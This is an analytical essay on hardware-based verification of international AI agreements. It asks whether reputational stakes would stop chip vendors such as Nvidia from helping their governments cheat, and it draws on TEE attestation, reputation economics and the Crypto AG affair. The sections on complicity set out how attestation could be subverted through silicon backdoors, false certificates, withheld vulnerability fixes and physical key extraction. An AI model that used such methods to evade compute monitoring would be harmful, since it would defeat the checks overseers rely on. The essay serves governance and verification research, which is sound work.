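# Commercial reputation as a safeguard against chip vendors helping their governments cheat

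## How an AI agreement comes to rest on a chip vendor's honesty

Governments that agree to limit artificial intelligence will want to check on each other, and several proposals would have them do so through the chips that run AI. Certain processors can sign a report stating which software they are running, and a foreign government could read that report without seeing the AI model. The signature can be trusted only if the company that designed the chip is honest, because that company issues the keys and certificates behind it. The company is also subject to the laws of a government that may have reasons to cheat. One reply is that commercial reputation would keep the company honest, since it sells to the whole world and would lose its market if it were caught helping a government cheat. That argument has to hold in a situation the chips were not designed for.

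Suppose two rival states agree that neither will release a powerful AI model widely until tests have measured how much it would help someone obtain a weapon of mass destruction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rule as an example. One state declares that its new model has passed, and the other wants proof. The second state could ask for the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, but then it would have its own copy of the model the agreement covers. Sending over its test questions instead would let the first state train the model to pass them.

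The vendor is the company that designs the chips and issues their keys and certificates. The home government is the state whose law applies to the vendor, and in this case it also has the model. The rival government is the state that wants proof.

Baker and colleagues point out that a state may refuse to restrain itself if it cannot tell whether the other side is restraining itself too, because one-sided restraint is a strategic loss. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) starts from the same need for checks that do not rely on goodwill. The ideal would be a neutral inspector who sees everything and reports only whether each side is complying. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding mechanisms to AI chips that would play this role between states.

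A chip's report can only cover computing that a state has declared. Finding secret data centres is a separate problem. Baker and colleagues treat chip features as one of six layers of verification, alongside others such as power sensors and whistleblower programmes. They list untrusted suppliers among the chip layer's severe security challenges.

### What the chip proves, and to whom

The relevant part of the chip is a trusted execution environment (TEE), or secure enclave, a protected area that hides data from whoever operates the machine and can prove to an outsider which software it runs. Vendors sell it mainly for cloud computing, where a customer runs a program on somebody else's hardware. The hardware owner's control software can normally read everything in the customer's memory, but a TEE encrypts that memory with a key the software cannot reach. As the program loads, the chip also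 computes a hash of it, a short number that changes if any byte of the program changes. Engineers call this number a measurement.

Large AI models do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover both the GPU and the central processor, which usually come from different vendors. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI computing, pairs an Intel or AMD central processor with an Nvidia GPU, and each chip signs its own report under its maker's certificates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls Nvidia's H100 the most relevant chip for governance because its trusted execution environment (TEE) is on the AI processor itself, but says the approach still needs research and development before it could be used for that purpose.

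The signed report is called an attestation. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how it works on the H100, partly by intercepting messages between components, since Nvidia keeps most of the system closed. The manufacturing process burns a secret number, different for every GPU and called the device identity key, into fuses on the silicon. Nvidia signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU. When the GPU starts up, it combines its secret with measurements of its firmware (the low-level software that runs the device) to derive a second key, the attestation key. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which signs the reports.

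Whoever checks a report goes up this ladder from the bottom:

1. The verifier collects five certificates, which lead from the attestation key to a root certificate that Nvidia has signed for itself. It swaps in its own stored copy of the root, in case someone has tampered with the one on the machine.
2. It checks each signature in the chain and asks an Nvidia online service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
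3. It fetches the report, checks the signature, and compares up to 64 measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings with a list of correct values. The list comes from another Nvidia service.

The verifier also supplies a random number that the report must contain, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

The GPU's attestation shows that the GPU is genuine and in the expected state, and the central processor's attestation covers the program. If the program's source code is public and anyone can rebuild it exactly, the rival government's engineers can compile it themselves and check whether they get the same measurement. They cannot do this for the lowest layers, the processor's microcode and security firmware, because the vendor does not publish their source code.

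So the vendor is involved at nearly every level of checking, and it is the only party at the top. Engineers call that top level the root of trust, meaning the key or component that all the other checks depend on and cannot test. A verifier can confirm that Nvidia signed a certificate, but not that Nvidia was telling the truth when it signed. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that anyone who holds a chip's key, or who can certify a new one, could in principle produce a valid report for any software without having the chip.

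*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how researchers chained together firmware flaws in an earlier generation of AMD server processors, extracted the root secret and could then forge attestations for the affected chips. A vendor would not need to break in, because it holds its certifying keys in the normal course of business. The paper says that AMD's technology "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one".

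### A trial between organisations on good terms

In August 2026 Google announced a pilot that resembles a small version of the treaty problem. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports how outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, without either side revealing its secrets to the other. Google wanted the test scores to be credible. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a model that has already seen the test questions to a student who has peeked at the exam.

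The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the tests. AVERI used prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons on subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, taken from a reserve that no model had ever processed. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context. Each side used PySyft, software supplied by the non-profit OpenMined, to submit its material and approve what would run. The evaluators never saw Gemini's weights, and according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

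The 2026 pilot ran on a machine rented in Google's cloud, with an Intel central processor and an Nvidia H100. Both parties checked the machine's attestation and then sent their material into the enclave over encrypted connections. The model answered the questions there, and only the agreed results came out. Both sides used real secrets, whereas an earlier trial had used stand-ins. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe that trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. In 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute ran the old public model GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset.

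Trask, Messing and colleagues claim that the compute provider and the hardware manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantee, not that the system needs no trust. A user who thinks collusion is unlikely can be very confident about which program ran and who saw the data, provided the software inside the enclave is trustworthy.

The pilot fell somewhat short of that standard. Outsiders could not inspect all of Google's code because part of it was proprietary, and replacing that part would have taken too much engineering for the project. AVERI knew and accepted this. Google also owned the model under test and operated the machine, and its own services helped check the machine by signing and verifying the attestation report. That seems a reasonable amount of trust between partners for a benchmark score.

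### Why states are a harder case

Companies can accept the remaining risk, because Google and a chip vendor would have to conspire to read some test questions, and it is hard to see what the vendor would gain. The closed firmware is also less worrying than it sounds. Trask, Messing and colleagues note that it is identical for every user of the hardware, so a cloud operator cannot use it to single out one customer.

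In an agreement between states, the machine stands on the home government's territory, and that government or a company under its law operates it. The commercial customer was protected because the operator and the chip vendor were separate. If the vendor is also under the home government's law, both answer to the one government with a motive to cheat. Google, Intel and Nvidia are all American companies, which was no great concern for a Singaporean institute asking about harmful content. It would concern a Chinese institute that was checking an American declaration about a dangerous model and found the same three companies supplying the hardware and the cloud service. An American institute would have the same concern about Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre.

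Gloria Z judges it "likely unacceptable" for a treaty to rely only on vendors from one country, and suggests that spreading the keys among several parties would help. The designers had in mind a commercial operator who wants to cut corners, whereas the adversary under a treaty is a state that wants to train models in secret and has large intelligence services and leverage over the vendors.

Trask, Messing and colleagues distinguish privacy, meaning that the operator cannot see the data, from veracity, meaning that the operator cannot claim to run one program while running another. A rival government cares about privacy because it has test questions to protect, but it entered the agreement for veracity. If veracity fails, that government keeps complying with an agreement the other side has broken.

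With present hardware, the home government might not need the vendor's help to cheat. Asad and colleagues say that AMD's design relies on the machine's physical host to refrain from invasive attacks on the hardware, and that researchers have demonstrated practical attacks of this kind on current TEEs. Under a treaty, the host is the party suspected of cheating. Gloria Z counts physically extracting keys among the easier options for a state. Gloria Z also thinks such security problems can be fixed with enough effort, but lists the vendor's position as root of trust among the problems that have no settled design. If that is right, the vendor's honesty becomes decisive only for a better-defended generation of chips, and an argument from reputation should be judged by how well it applies to them.

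### What a complicit vendor could do

From here on, complicity means any knowing help by the vendor, willing or compelled, that lets its home government deceive the rival government. This includes a company that objects to its government's order but then obeys it, and excludes honest mistakes and thefts of keys. Asad and colleagues list what a user must take on trust from AMD: no backdoors in the silicon, safe root keys, authentic certificates, and sound firmware. Their list suggests three forms that such help could take.

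The vendor could build a backdoor, a deliberate hidden weakness, into every chip, and outsiders have little means of inspecting a finished chip for one. Every customer would receive it, including the vendor's own government and its allies. Giving everyone the same chip, which reassured the cloud customer, does not protect the rival government, because the home government wants to cheat on its own machines, and those would have the backdoor too.

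The vendor could instead leave its products sound and issue false certificates for particular machines, which would then pass as genuine chips in the expected state. A small number of machines could be enough, based on Gloria Z's rough calculation about unreported computing. One per cent of a 10,000-GPU data centre is 100 GPUs. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second each, they would perform nearly 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 100 days, which is about the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.

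A vendor could also help its government cheat by staying silent about a known flaw. Complicated chips have unintended flaws, and people who find them often tell the vendor first, as Gu and colleagues did with what they found on the H100. The vendor could pass such a finding to its government and withhold the fix, without altering any product or signing a false certificate. Verifiers depend on the vendor here too, because they reject outdated firmware only after learning that it is unsafe, and the vendor publishes the correct values and the revocations. Until the vendor acts, a machine with the flaw keeps producing reports that pass every check.

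## The argument from reputation and what it assumes

The simplest reason to think that a vendor would refuse to help its government cheat is that it could lose too much business if caught. A leading chip vendor sells to cloud companies, hospitals and governments across most of the world. These customers cannot inspect the chips, so they rely on the vendor's honesty. If they learned that it had built in a backdoor or signed false certificates for its government, they would wonder whether it had deceived them too, and its competitors would encourage those doubts. The vendor would be risking decades of profit, probably more than any government would offer in return. The home government also has a reason not to ask, because a scandal would hurt the rest of its technology industry.

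The argument from reputation does not need anyone at the company to care about the agreement, since a vendor that cared only about profit would also refuse to help its government cheat. It also applies to chips that already exist, unlike most of the alternatives. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues look for ways to verify agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They point out that nobody knows how to image the tens of billions of transistors in a finished advanced chip without destroying it, or how to prove that two chips are identical. A state could take dozens of chips apart and still not know whether the next one had a backdoor. They consider having both sides build the hardware together, which could expose the trade secrets of the leading chip companies, or using simpler chips that a state can check after delivery, which would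 probably be slower. If reputation were enough, states could avoid both problems.

### Who relies on it

The commercial use of secure enclaves already relies on this argument. The guarantee that Trask and colleagues describe uses encryption and signatures, but it holds only if the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer have "insufficient incentives to collude" against the user. The paper does not spell out those incentives, which is reasonable for a trial among willing partners, but somebody would need to do so for a treaty.

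Nvidia has come closest to doing so in public. In July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned the company to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip it sold to Chinese customers (Fortune, 2025). *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the American think tank CSIS, traces the allegation to claims by US experts that the chips could reveal users' locations or accept a remote shutdown. Meanwhile, some American politicians wanted more control over exported chips. In May, Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where high-performance AI chips are.

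Nvidia replied to both governments in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The statement denies that Nvidia's GPUs have backdoors or kill switches and says they never should. It says that building them in would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip backed by the US National Security Agency, which gave the government a way to read what users had encrypted. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and in Nvidia's account the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence. Later that month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company was also talking to the authorities in Beijing to reassure them, according to Fortune (2025).

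The statement is good evidence that Nvidia sees customers' trust as valuable. It is weaker evidence about what Nvidia would do under secret pressure, because the company was arguing against a public proposal that it had commercial reasons to oppose. Its denial also covers only backdoors, kill switches and spyware, and not other forms of complicity such as issuing a false certificate for one machine.

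Ren Zhengfei, the founder of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, made the same argument six years earlier. Asked by the BBC about spying for Beijing, he said Huawei would not risk disgusting customers all over the world, because "We would lose all our business" and then it could not repay the banks. *5G and Huawei's fate* (2019), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, collects these remarks. Huawei did have a lot to lose, since its products were in use in 170 countries at the time, according to CBS News' *Huawei founder says he would defy Chinese law on intelligence gathering*. The US government was still considering a complete ban on them. American officials who found Ren's argument unconvincing should expect Chinese officials to find Nvidia's unconvincing too.

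CSIS warns that even openly announced controls, such as location checks, could push customers towards suppliers that seem more neutral. During the Clipper dispute, it says, European and Asian firms began marketing alternatives on grounds of privacy and sovereignty, while US technology companies lost business. If customers dislike a known control, they would presumably dislike a secret one more. But the episode bears only on how customers react to government access, not on whether they would discover it, because the Clipper Chip was public from the start.

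### Reputation, law and character

A vendor might also refuse because it fears punishment or because the people running it are honest. Public statements tend to combine these separate reasons. Nvidia's statement, for example, cites customers' trust, laws that require companies to fix vulnerabilities, and what the company considers the right way to build trustworthy systems.

Legal penalties such as fines, damages and prosecution require a court or regulator that is willing to act, and a government's own courts are unlikely to punish a company for obeying that government. Customers can impose a reputational penalty without a court, by taking their business elsewhere when they trust a company less. Reputation therefore seems suited to cases in which the law may protect a vendor that helps its government cheat.

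A company's character is different from its incentives. Ren made a claim about incentives when he told the BBC that backdoors would ruin Huawei, and a claim about character when he told CBS News that Huawei would "firmly reject" a demand for backdoors even if Chinese law required them. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, makes a similar distinction, using "trust" for the expectation that someone will do something and "reputation" for the belief that someone is something. The argument for relying on chip vendors is mostly about trust in this sense, although it is usually called an argument about reputation. A foreign government can estimate a company's incentives from its sales and profits, but it has much less evidence about the character of the company's directors, who may have left by the time their character matters.

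### Future profits as a bond

The economists Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would keep a seller of ordinary products honest if no court enforced its promises. In their model, buyers cannot judge quality before they buy, and managers want only to maximise wealth. Buyers share information freely, so if the seller cheats one of them, all of them know by the next period and stop buying.

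The threat of losing future customers is not enough to keep a seller honest if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production. An honest seller then makes no profit, so it loses no profit when those customers leave. It does better by selling shoddy goods once at the price of good ones. Buyers can work this out too, so they refuse to pay for quality.

The solution is a price above cost, which gives an honest seller an extra profit, called a rent, in every period. The seller will stay honest if those future rents are worth more today than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare the premium to "protection money" that customers pay for good behaviour.

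High profits attract competitors, but Klein and Leffler argue that these competitors will not undercut the price, because buyers distrust a seller who charges too little. Sellers compete instead by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as advertising or specialised equipment. This spending works like collateral, because a seller who cheats loses it. Chip design fits this description well, since a design that nobody will buy is not worth much, and CSIS puts the cost of designing a leading AI processor at more than $500 million.

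A vendor's revenue is therefore a poor measure of how much it has to lose. The relevant measure is the profit it could not replace by using its people, factories and money for something else. A company with large sales and thin margins may have less at stake than a smaller one with a near-monopoly.

A near-monopoly may also help. Rasmusen (2012), in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, shows that a firm can stake its reputation in one market on its conduct in another, but only if it has a monopoly on at least one product. Nvidia's August statement lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and game consoles among the uses of its GPUs. If customers for all of these would react to a false attestation in a treaty data centre, Nvidia would be staking much more than its profit on the treaty chips. But they may not all react, and customers of a near-monopoly have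 fewer alternative suppliers.

Klein and Leffler's footnotes contain some qualifications that matter more for chips than for the hamburgers they mention as an example:

- If buyers share information imperfectly or forget, cheating pays better and the premium has to be higher.
- If buyers cannot tell which firm made a product, the damage from cheating spreads over the whole industry, so each firm has less reason to be honest. Nvidia's phrase about trust in US technology describes a loss of this shared kind. Whatever part of it fell on AMD, Intel or American cloud companies would not deter Nvidia.
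- If everyone knows the date of a firm's last sale, no premium is large enough. The firm will cheat in the last period because it has no later sales to lose, so buyers will not trust it then, which makes the period before effectively the last one, and so on back to the start. The problem goes away if nobody knows the date. A vendor that expected export controls to close a foreign market on a particular day would have little reason to protect its name there.

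Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, calculated how large the premium must be. The premium has two jobs in this model: it stops the seller from cutting quality for a quick profit, and it repays what the seller spent on earning a good name. In the working-paper version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), the result is a short formula:

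price = cost of good quality + r × (cost of good quality − cost of minimum quality)

Here r is the discount rate, the percentage by which people value money a year from now less than money today, if each period is one year. Suppose an honest product costs $100 to make, a shoddy one costs $60, and r is 10%. The seller saves $40 by cheating, but a premium of $4 on every honest sale is enough to prevent it, because the seller would save the $40 only once and can keep earning the premium by staying honest.

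This assumes that buyers always notice poor quality after one period. Shapiro also considers features that are hard to judge even after purchase, such as safety. If buyers notice the true quality only some of the time, r in the formula has to be divided by the chance that they notice. In the example, a one-in-ten chance raises the premium from $4 to $40, and a one-in-a-hundred chance raises it to $400, four times the cost of the product. Whether a vendor uses an attestation key honestly is about as hard to judge as a feature can be, because a customer could use a chip for its whole life without learning anything about what the vendor had signed for somebody else.

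In Shapiro's formula, raising the minimum quality that a seller can get away with reduces the gain from cheating, so a smaller premium is enough to prevent it. For an AI agreement, the equivalent would be any technical check that limits how much cheating a dishonest vendor could enable.

### When buyers cannot tell cheating from bad luck

In these models, a buyer who notices poor quality knows that the seller is to blame, but real products also fail by accident. Cabral allows for this in a repeated game, where players face the same choice many times and can respond to what happened earlier. Making a good product takes the seller effort, and even a good product sometimes fails, while a bad one always does.

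Suppose honest effort costs 60 cents for every dollar a working product is worth. If good products never fail, the seller will stay honest as long as it values a dollar next period at more than 60 cents today. If a quarter of good products fail anyway, the threshold rises to 80 cents, so the seller has to be more patient.

The best buyers can do in this game is to stop buying for a while after each failure, even though the seller was probably honest. If they never stopped, every seller would cheat, and if they left forever after one failure, no honest seller would survive. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied the same problem in cartels, whose members cannot be sure whether a low price comes from weak demand or a cheating partner.

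All complicated chips have flaws, and a customer who abandoned every vendor that admitted to one would soon have nobody to buy from. Customers therefore forgive flaws, including deliberate weaknesses that look like mistakes.

A long record of good behaviour can weaken reputation as a safeguard. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) models a long-lived player who may be one of two types. One type always behaves well, and the other behaves well only when that serves its interests. The player's partners do not know which type it is, and they never see what it does, only signals whose likelihood depends on its behaviour. Over time they become so sure of their opinion that one more bad signal hardly changes it. The opportunistic type can then commit a small lapse with almost no damage to its reputation, and it keeps doing so until the lapses add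 up and reveal its type. The paper proves that such a player cannot keep an undeserved good reputation forever.

In a vendor's case, the first half of that story is the worrying part, because a company that people have trusted for thirty years can explain away one odd vulnerability more easily than a newcomer can. However, the theorem assumes that no single signal is conclusive, and a leaked order from the home government would be close to conclusive. It also doesn't establish how long the truth takes to come out. Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations can last if something keeps renewing the uncertainty about a player's type, and a change of management might do that for a company.

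### When a vendor would refuse

None of these papers deals with a government asking a company for a secret favour, but their reasoning gives a condition for when the company should say no. It needs five quantities:

- L is the value of the business that the vendor would lose if its complicity came out.
- q is the chance, in any one year, that somebody discovers the complicity and shows that it was deliberate.
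- r is the vendor's discount rate.
- B is what the home government offers for helping, in money or favours.
- C is what refusing would cost the vendor, such as penalties or lost government contracts.

If the vendor agrees, it gains B and avoids C, and from then on it lives with the threat of losing L. To see what that threat costs it today, think about the position one year later. With probability q the secret is out and the vendor has lost L. Otherwise nothing has happened and it faces exactly the same threat as before. So today's cost, call it V, must equal the average of those two outcomes, discounted by one year:

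V = (q × L + (1 − q) × V) / (1 + r)

Solving for V gives L × q/(q + r). A vendor that cares only about money will refuse if

L × q/(q + r) > B + C

The fraction q/(q + r) is the share of the possible loss that the vendor weighs in its decision. It is close to one if discovery would come quickly and close to zero if discovery would probably come too late for the vendor to care much. The table's loss of $500 billion and discount rate of 10% are illustrative and do not estimate any company's position.

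| Yearly chance of discovery and attribution (q) | Chance within ten years | Expected loss in today's money |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | about $333 billion |
| 2% | 18% | about $83 billion |
| 0.2% | 2% | about $10 billion |

Even if the yearly chance of discovery, q, is 2%, five-sixths of the threat disappears, because discovery would take fifty years on average. If the home government's offer and the cost of refusing total $20 billion, the vendor in the table would refuse at 2% and agree at 0.2%. It would break even at about 0.42%, and probably nobody could estimate q precisely enough to tell which side of that a real vendor was on.

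People who argue from reputation usually focus on L, the size of the market at stake. But when discovery is unlikely, q, the chance of discovery, matters just as much. If that chance were only 0.2%, the loss would have to be about $4.25 trillion, instead of $500 billion, to match the deterrent in the 2% row. Impatience also weakens the deterrent. With a 2% chance of discovery, doubling the discount rate to 20% cuts the expected loss from $83 billion to about $45 billion.

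The formula treats the risk as permanent. That seems right for a backdoor, since people can keep studying the chips. It may also be right for a false certificate if the rival government kept a copy. But it probably overstates the risk for a vendor that only delays a fix, because once the fix is out, the delay looks like ordinary slowness and the evidence gets weaker every year.

It also leaves out false accusations, which Cabral's model suggests are important. An honest vendor can lose business too if customers believe a rumour, and the H20 dispute shows how a government can raise suspicions about a vendor that denies any wrongdoing. The vendor is deterred only by the additional risk that comes with guilt. Suppose an honest vendor has a 1% yearly chance of losing the same $500 billion through a false accusation, and a complicit vendor's total yearly chance is 2%. The honest vendor still has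 an expected loss of about $45 billion, so the deterrent shrinks from $83 billion to about $38 billion. A rival government that accuses vendors carelessly therefore weakens their incentive to stay honest, which it depends on.

### The premises

The argument holds only if four assumptions are all true. Strength in one does not make up for the failure of another. A huge market does not deter cheating if q is close to zero, and neither L nor q deters a vendor that has no choice.

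1. Somebody would discover the complicity and show that it was deliberate. The customers in Klein and Leffler's model learn about cheating automatically. Here somebody would have to find evidence that a vendor and a government were both trying to hide, and would have to be willing to publish it.

2. Customers would leave. In the economic models the seller cheats the buyers themselves. A vendor that signed false certificates for a few of its own government's machines would have cheated a foreign state, and a hospital in a third country might not mind enough to replace its equipment.

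3. The vendor is free to refuse. The condition treats C as a price that the vendor can choose to pay, but a government may be able to compel it. When Ren told the BBC that Huawei would never install backdoors, RNZ (2019) set the remark beside a Chinese law that requires companies to "support, co-operate with and collaborate in national intelligence work".

4. The people who decide would bear the loss. The formula treats the vendor as one person who weighs the company's whole future. In practice a few executives or engineers might make the decision, and the shareholders and staff of a later decade might pay for it.

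## Crypto AG: a trusted supplier that served two intelligence agencies

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments, and for most of its history it helped American intelligence read what those governments encrypted. The company depended on trust even more than a chip vendor does, since a cipher machine that gives away its owner's secrets is worse than none, but the fear of losing customers did not keep it honest. Some customers had found weaknesses in the machines by the 1970s, yet the deception went on until 2018.

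Most of the evidence comes from the two agencies' own accounts. According to NPR, Greg Miller of the Washington Post obtained a secret CIA history of the operation, and the German broadcaster ZDF obtained a similar account by West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND. The two outlets and Swiss television published their findings in February 2020. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* tells the story at length, and its writers advised the journalists on technical matters. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) is the report of the parliamentary delegation that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services. The delegation had no doubt that the CIA history was authentic, though it found mistakes in the passages about Switzerland. The figures for how much traffic the agencies could read may be too high, because they come from people who had reason to be proud of them.

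### An understanding with the founder

Boris Hagelin, the Swedish engineer who founded Crypto AG, made his fortune when the US Army adopted his portable cipher machine in the Second World War. He was a close friend of William Friedman, one of the leading American codebreakers. After the war most countries used Hagelin's equipment, and the Americans and British could read the messages encrypted with it. They risked losing that ability with his new model, the CX-52.

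In January 1950 Friedman proposed that Hagelin sell only machines the Americans could break and let the CIA control sales of the secure ones. Hagelin would receive $700,000 and move to the United States with his family. Friedman's superiors rejected the plan because they did not trust Hagelin. The National Security Archive (2020), an American research archive, describes a 1951 meeting between the two men at a Washington club that reportedly laid the basis for a "gentlemen's understanding". Friedman's superiors also rejected a revised proposal that year, but Hagelin went home and behaved as if they had accepted it. He told the Americans who his customers were and sent Friedman a nearly finished CX-52 to study.

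Hagelin had reasons to help besides friendship and money. The US Army was breaching its contract with him by letting its surplus wartime machines flood the market, which was severely hurting his sales. According to Crypto Museum, American officials used the surplus as leverage over him, since they could always release more. He therefore had both a payment for helping (B in the earlier formula) and a cost of refusing (C).

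Hagelin's commercial interests sometimes conflicted with the restrictions on his sales. In 1957, with unsold CX-52s piling up, he secretly sold 347 machines to countries on the forbidden list. He wanted the extra sales, and there is no sign that he was worried about his reputation.

The CIA put the arrangement in writing in 1960. Hagelin could sell anything to NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland, but a chart attached to the agreement limited what he could sell to everyone else. The CIA paid him $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant.

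Until the 1960s the company had mostly kept good machines away from certain countries. Then it began to deceive the buyers of the machines it did sell. The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the United States, agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals so that different customers got different ideas of how to use the machines securely. In 1965 an NSA mathematician altered the CX-52 so that its pattern took longer to repeat. This looked like an improvement, but the NSA could predict how the pattern moved. Hagelin knew this and kept quiet. The company advertised the new version as more secure, and customers ordered it in large numbers.

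Nobody had bought Crypto AG at this point. It belonged to a private businessman with a respected name and rising sales.

### The secret purchase

In 1967, when Hagelin was in his mid-seventies, a French official approached him about selling the company to the French and German governments. Hagelin told the CIA. Two years of bargaining followed, and the French were shut out. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND bought Crypto AG for 25 million Swiss francs, then about $7 million, and took half each. They hid their ownership behind a holding company in Liechtenstein and a law firm that did not know who the real owners were.

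From then on, the two agencies decided which algorithms the machines would use. Their output looked random to a customer, but someone who knew the hidden weakness could break the encryption with enough computing power. A magazine article in 1998 claimed that the machines sent the secret key along with each message. Crypto Museum says this was true of only one model, a voice encryptor used by the Syrian army.

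Most of the staff did not know that the company served intelligence agencies. Engineers designed strong algorithms, and then managers told them to use weaker ones from outside the company. In 1978 a new engineer, Mengia Caflisch, designed a data encryptor that the NSA could not break. The NSA found out too late to stop production of the first 50, but it allowed their sale because the buyers would be banks.

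Crypto AG's turnover more than tripled between 1970 and 1975, and around 1980 the company had about $20 million in cash. The BND spent much of its share of the profits on other operations. By 1977 the NSA was reading about 57% of the encrypted messages it intercepted, and it estimated that without Crypto AG it would have read 29% or less.

American allies had little protection. The partners had agreed that NATO members could buy secure machines, but the NSA kept taking countries off the list, including Spain, Greece, Italy, Türkiye and eventually Belgium. The BND objected to selling weak machines to allies. This history gives a chip vendor's customers in friendly countries little reason to assume that their governments' alliances would keep them out of such a scheme.

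### What the agencies were paying for

A good reputation is supposed to deter cheating, because a seller who cheats loses it. The CIA and the BND, however, bought Crypto AG for its reputation. They could have set up a cipher firm for less, but nobody would have trusted it. Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, in *Operation Rubicon*, call the customers that came with the purchase a key part of its success, and count over sixty countries among them. Swissinfo reports that more than 100 countries bought the devices. Crypto AG itself claimed customers in 130, in a prospectus quoted by Schneier (2008) in *NSA Backdoors in Crypto AG Ciphering Machines*.

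Swiss neutrality was part of Crypto AG's appeal to foreign governments. GPDel explains that because Switzerland belongs to no military alliance, other states have little reason to expect a threat from it, and companies based there benefit from that image abroad. The delegation adds that this is why a foreign intelligence service might want to use a Swiss company as cover. An Egyptian or Indonesian official who avoided American equipment for fear of American spying would have found a Swiss supplier reassuring.

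Switzerland was neutral, but by the autumn of 1993 its foreign intelligence service had learned who owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. The service collected technical details so that it could break the machines' encryption too, and later did so with American consent. It kept what it knew from successive defence ministers for a quarter of a century. GPDel concludes that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what the company did.

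### Complaints and repairs

The customers were governments, and some employed good cryptographers. Several found real weaknesses and complained. The table follows Crypto Museum's account of what happened next.

| Customer | What it complained about | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Syria, by 1976 | A weak voice encryptor | The head of research gave it a secure algorithm, and the NSA lost the traffic |
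| Italy and Egypt, 1976 | The H-460, an early electronic machine | They accepted a new algorithm, which the NSA could still break with more effort |
| Egypt, 1978 | The T-450, a teleprinter encryptor | It accepted an NSA repair, kept complaining, and finally went to an Austrian supplier |
| Argentina, 1979 | A flaw that its navy found in the HC-500 series | It accepted an NSA repair |
| Chile, early 1980s | Weak algorithms | It threatened to buy from the rival firm Datotek, then stayed when offered an exclusive algorithm |
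| Argentina, after the 1982 Falklands War | Proof that its adversaries had read its messages | It accepted that old voice scramblers were to blame and kept buying |

Most of these customers had good technical grounds for suspicion, but most stayed. They seem to have treated each weakness as a mistake the company could correct. Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor whom the agencies recruited around 1980, was especially good at encouraging this view. He would admit the flaw, point out that the algorithm dated from before his time, and offer a better one. His replacement for the HC-500 algorithm resisted the attacks that customers knew about, but the agencies could break it as easily as before. After the Falklands War, he bluffed. Buyers in Cabral's model have to forgive some failures, and Widman relied on Crypto AG's customers to do the same.

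Argentina's behaviour in 1979 also contradicts Klein and Leffler's assumption that a cheated buyer tells all the others. Argentina wanted to use the flaw against its neighbours, so it asked Crypto AG not to warn them.

Customers who left Crypto AG did not always find an independent supplier. Egypt chose the Austrian firm Mils Electronic, which the BND controlled, though it is unclear how far this affected its machines. Libya bought from Gretag, a Swiss rival whose machines were secure. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein insisted on domestic production, and by the end of the 1980s Crypto AG had lost most of its Iraqi business.

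### The public warnings

Crypto AG's head of research, Peter Frutiger, lost his job in March 1977 after repairing the Syrian machines. That year, according to GPDel, the former head of research told the Swiss federal police that American and German intelligence owned the company and had it build weaknesses into machines for export. The police asked the army's signals office for help. It took until 1982 to obtain a suitable machine from a neighbouring country. A year later the office reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although it had found that the circuit did not match the description in the manual. By then the police had shelved the idea of a criminal inquiry.

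The allegation was correct and came from the person best placed to know, but specialists with one of the machines to examine still could not show that the weakness was deliberate.

President Reagan gave customers a different kind of warning in April 1986. After a bomb exploded in La Belle, a West Berlin discotheque, he ordered air strikes on Libya and said the evidence of Libyan responsibility was direct, precise and irrefutable. Der Spiegel (1996) inferred that American agencies had been reading encrypted messages between Tripoli and the Libyan embassy in East Berlin. Libya and Iran were both Crypto AG customers. The Iranians questioned the company's salesman, Hans Bühler, but kept using the machines. In 1988 the agencies decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, 80% to 90% of all that Iran sent.

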